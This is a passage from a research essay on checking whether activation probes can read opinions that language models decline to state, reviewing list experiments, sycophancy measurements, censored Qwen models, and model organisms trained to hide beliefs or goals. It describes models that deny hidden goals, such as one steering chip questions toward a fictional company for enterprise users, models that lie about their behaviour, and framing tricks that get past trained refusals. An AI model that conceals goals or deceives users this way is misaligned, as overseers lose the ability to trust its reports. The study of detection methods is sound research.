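A probe is most useful when a model won't state an opinion, but that is also when its reading is hardest to check. In Timoneda's experiment, Gemma gave no user a position on abortion, so a probe's reading can't be compared with a stated answer. The probe has to be checked on framings in which the model does state a position, and those differ systematically from the others because developers train models to hold back on particular subjects. An AUROC of 0.95 on railways and minimum wages is weak evidence that the probe works on abortion if the model answers on the first two and never on the third.

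The gap narrows if the researcher can find statements that the model answers in one framing and declines to answer in another. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) offers a suitable definition, under which a model can be said to believe something if pressure keeps it from saying so, but it does say so once the researcher removes the pressure and changes as little else as possible. For an opinion, the pressure might be an instruction to stay neutral.

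But removing the pressure often brings in a new character. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Qwen models that make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly. One of the best ways to get the truth was to replace the chat format with a document in which a censored "Chinese AI" answers and then an "Unbiased AI" does. That works for facts because the truth about Tiananmen doesn't depend on who reports it, but on abortion we would learn what the model thinks an unbiased AI would say.

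Models also refuse less often when a user argues with them than when the user asks for their opinion. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, with another model playing a user who was neutral, in favor or against. In one condition the user asked for the assistant's opinion over five turns, and in the other the user only argued. Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of the conversations where the user asked, while almost no model refused when the user argued.

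But the models largely expressed the user's own view. The median assistant took whichever side the user took on 50% of topics when asked and on 79% when the user argued. In the debates, Llama 4 Maverick kept a position regardless of the user on only one of the 38 topics. Models don't inevitably follow the user this way, since Claude Opus 4.6 kept its position on 55% of topics in both conditions and Kimi K2 did so on 61% in the debates.

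These behavioral results are evidence, though not proof, that most of the models lack stable opinions on most contested topics. In the debates, the judge scored an assistant that conceded the user's points as agreeing, but people concede points without changing their minds. If the models do hold stable opinions, the probe's reading should stay the same while the assistant concedes. Nobody seems to have tested this.

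A list experiment avoids both the new character and the argumentative user. Social scientists invented the method for questions that people don't answer honestly. Half the respondents see a list of harmless statements, the other half see the same list with a sensitive one added, and everyone reports only how many they agree with. The difference between the average counts estimates how many endorse the sensitive statement:

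$$\tau = E[Y_{\text{with}}] - E[Y_{\text{without}}]$$

Chupilkin (2026), in *Hidden Topics*, ran a list experiment, in which a model reports how many statements on a list it agrees with, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5, with 100 runs per list. The harmless statements were two obvious truths and two obvious falsehoods, so an accurate count is 2. If adding "Torture can sometimes be justified" raised the average to 2.7, the model would be endorsing that statement in about 70% of runs.

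All three models showed some approval of mass surveillance, and Claude and Gemini also showed some approval of torture, discrimination and a first nuclear strike. Asked directly for a yes or no, Claude endorsed none of the four, and Gemini and GPT-5 endorsed only surveillance. Only GPT-5 was therefore consistent across the two methods. Adding the false statement "The Sun rises in the West" to the list didn't raise the count, which suggests that a longer list doesn't automatically inflate it.

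That control is weaker than it looks because the Sun statement is plainly false, so it can't show how a model counts a statement that is merely arguable. "Can sometimes be justified" is also a very easy standard to meet. A harmless but debatable item, such as whether cats make better pets than dogs, would be a fairer comparison. If the count and the direct answer also disagree on that item, the gap isn't evidence of concealment. Chupilkin also cautions against reading the results as true beliefs and prefers to call them latent evaluative tendencies.

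Even so, a list experiment measures an undisclosed opinion through the model's behavior, when otherwise only the probe would be available. A researcher could run one on an open-weight model for fifty topics the model won't discuss, then check whether the probe ranks the topics in the same order as the experiment does.

### Models with a planted belief

The cleanest labels come from model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to hide something. But it is hard to know whether the training worked. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that a model trained to say that the sky is green may be lying, may have come to believe it, or may be saying it by reflex, without any belief behind it. The paper reviewed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

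They then trained 13 models of their own, from seven designs, and checked whether the belief appeared in the models' written reasoning. Models of one design secretly believe that the user is female. They deny knowing the user's gender, yet use feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French. Models of the design closest to an opinion avoid or reframe requests that could increase animal suffering, such as requests for recipes with meat, and deny doing so.

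Lie detectors that had worked on models told to lie did much worse here. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65 for the two activation probes and for a detector based on output probabilities. A judge that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected for beliefs that show up in that reasoning. They acknowledge that this is circular, since proving that a model holds a hidden belief already requires some way of detecting it.

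Hollinsworth and colleagues got far better results on the same seven designs plus one of their own. They trained larger, mostly nonlinear probes on about 153,000 transcripts labeled by whether the assistant had said something it knew to be false. The probes' AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight designs, including the one about animal welfare.

The two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable, because balanced accuracy depends on a threshold and AUROC doesn't. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the lies that a monitor could recognize from the model's reasoning. A much simpler method, comparing how likely the model is to answer "Yes" and "No" when asked whether it told the truth, did as well as the probe, with a median of 0.913 against 0.908. Anyone probing for an undisclosed opinion should first try the equivalent, comparing the probabilities of "support" and "oppose",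 even if the model writes neither.

One test of whether a probe reading belongs to the model or to a persona uses a model trained to hide a goal. When the system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies having any such goal. When the prompt says the user is on the free tier, it behaves normally. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials made to enterprise customers, but only 2% of the same denials made to free users.

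Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. If that's right, an auditor who tested only the free tier would have found an honest model. But the AUROC on the free tier was 0.75, so the persona's denials of the hidden goal tended to score as more false than denials of goals the model never had. That could be a trace of the enterprise persona's goal or just a reaction to the subject of the question.

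The same probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.98 on the censored political topics for all but the smallest model. However, the true and false answers on these topics differ in wording, so the probes could have been responding to official phrasing. These questions are also factual, and the probes detect false statements. They would have nothing to detect if a model simply declined to discuss a matter of opinion such as the wealth tax.

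Planted beliefs may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a much weaker signal for political censorship in two Chinese models than for any model with a planted trigger.

No published study seems to have planted a hidden political opinion and tested an opinion probe on it, although the methods needed to do so exist. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model told to hide its assigned political identity never mentioned it in its reasoning, yet its decisions still shifted. Similarly, in *Don't Change My View* (2025), a system prompt made a model believe a conspiracy theory that the model didn't mention, and the belief was detectable from its answers to general political questions. Both setups are flawed for testing a probe because the identity or theory is written in the prompt, where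 the probe can detect it. Cooney and colleagues avoid this problem by generating answers with such a prompt in place, deleting the prompt, and training the model on the answers.

A researcher could use that method to train two copies of one model, one to favor the wealth tax when it drafts speeches or ranks budgets and the other to oppose it. Both would also learn to decline in the same words when asked directly. The researcher would first confirm that each opinion carries over to tasks outside the training data, then repeat the process for many topics, assigning the sides at random. Because the questions and refusals would be identical for both copies, a text baseline could do no better than chance. If the probe's readings still matched the sides the copies were trained to take, the wording couldn't be the reason. If they didn't, the probe might have failed, or the training might have given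 the models a habit instead of an opinion. The tasks outside the training data would be the best way to tell which had happened.
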